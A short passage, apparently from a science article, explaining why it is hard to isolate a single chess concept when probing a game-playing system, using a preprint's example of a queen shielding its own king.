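A researcher could try a similar experiment in chess by removing a knight from the board and seeing how the value changes. But removing a knight also changes mobility, threats and perhaps the safety of the king. McGrath and colleagues' preprint gives the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. The queen can't move without exposing the king to check, so there is no way to change only whether the opponent can capture the queen.
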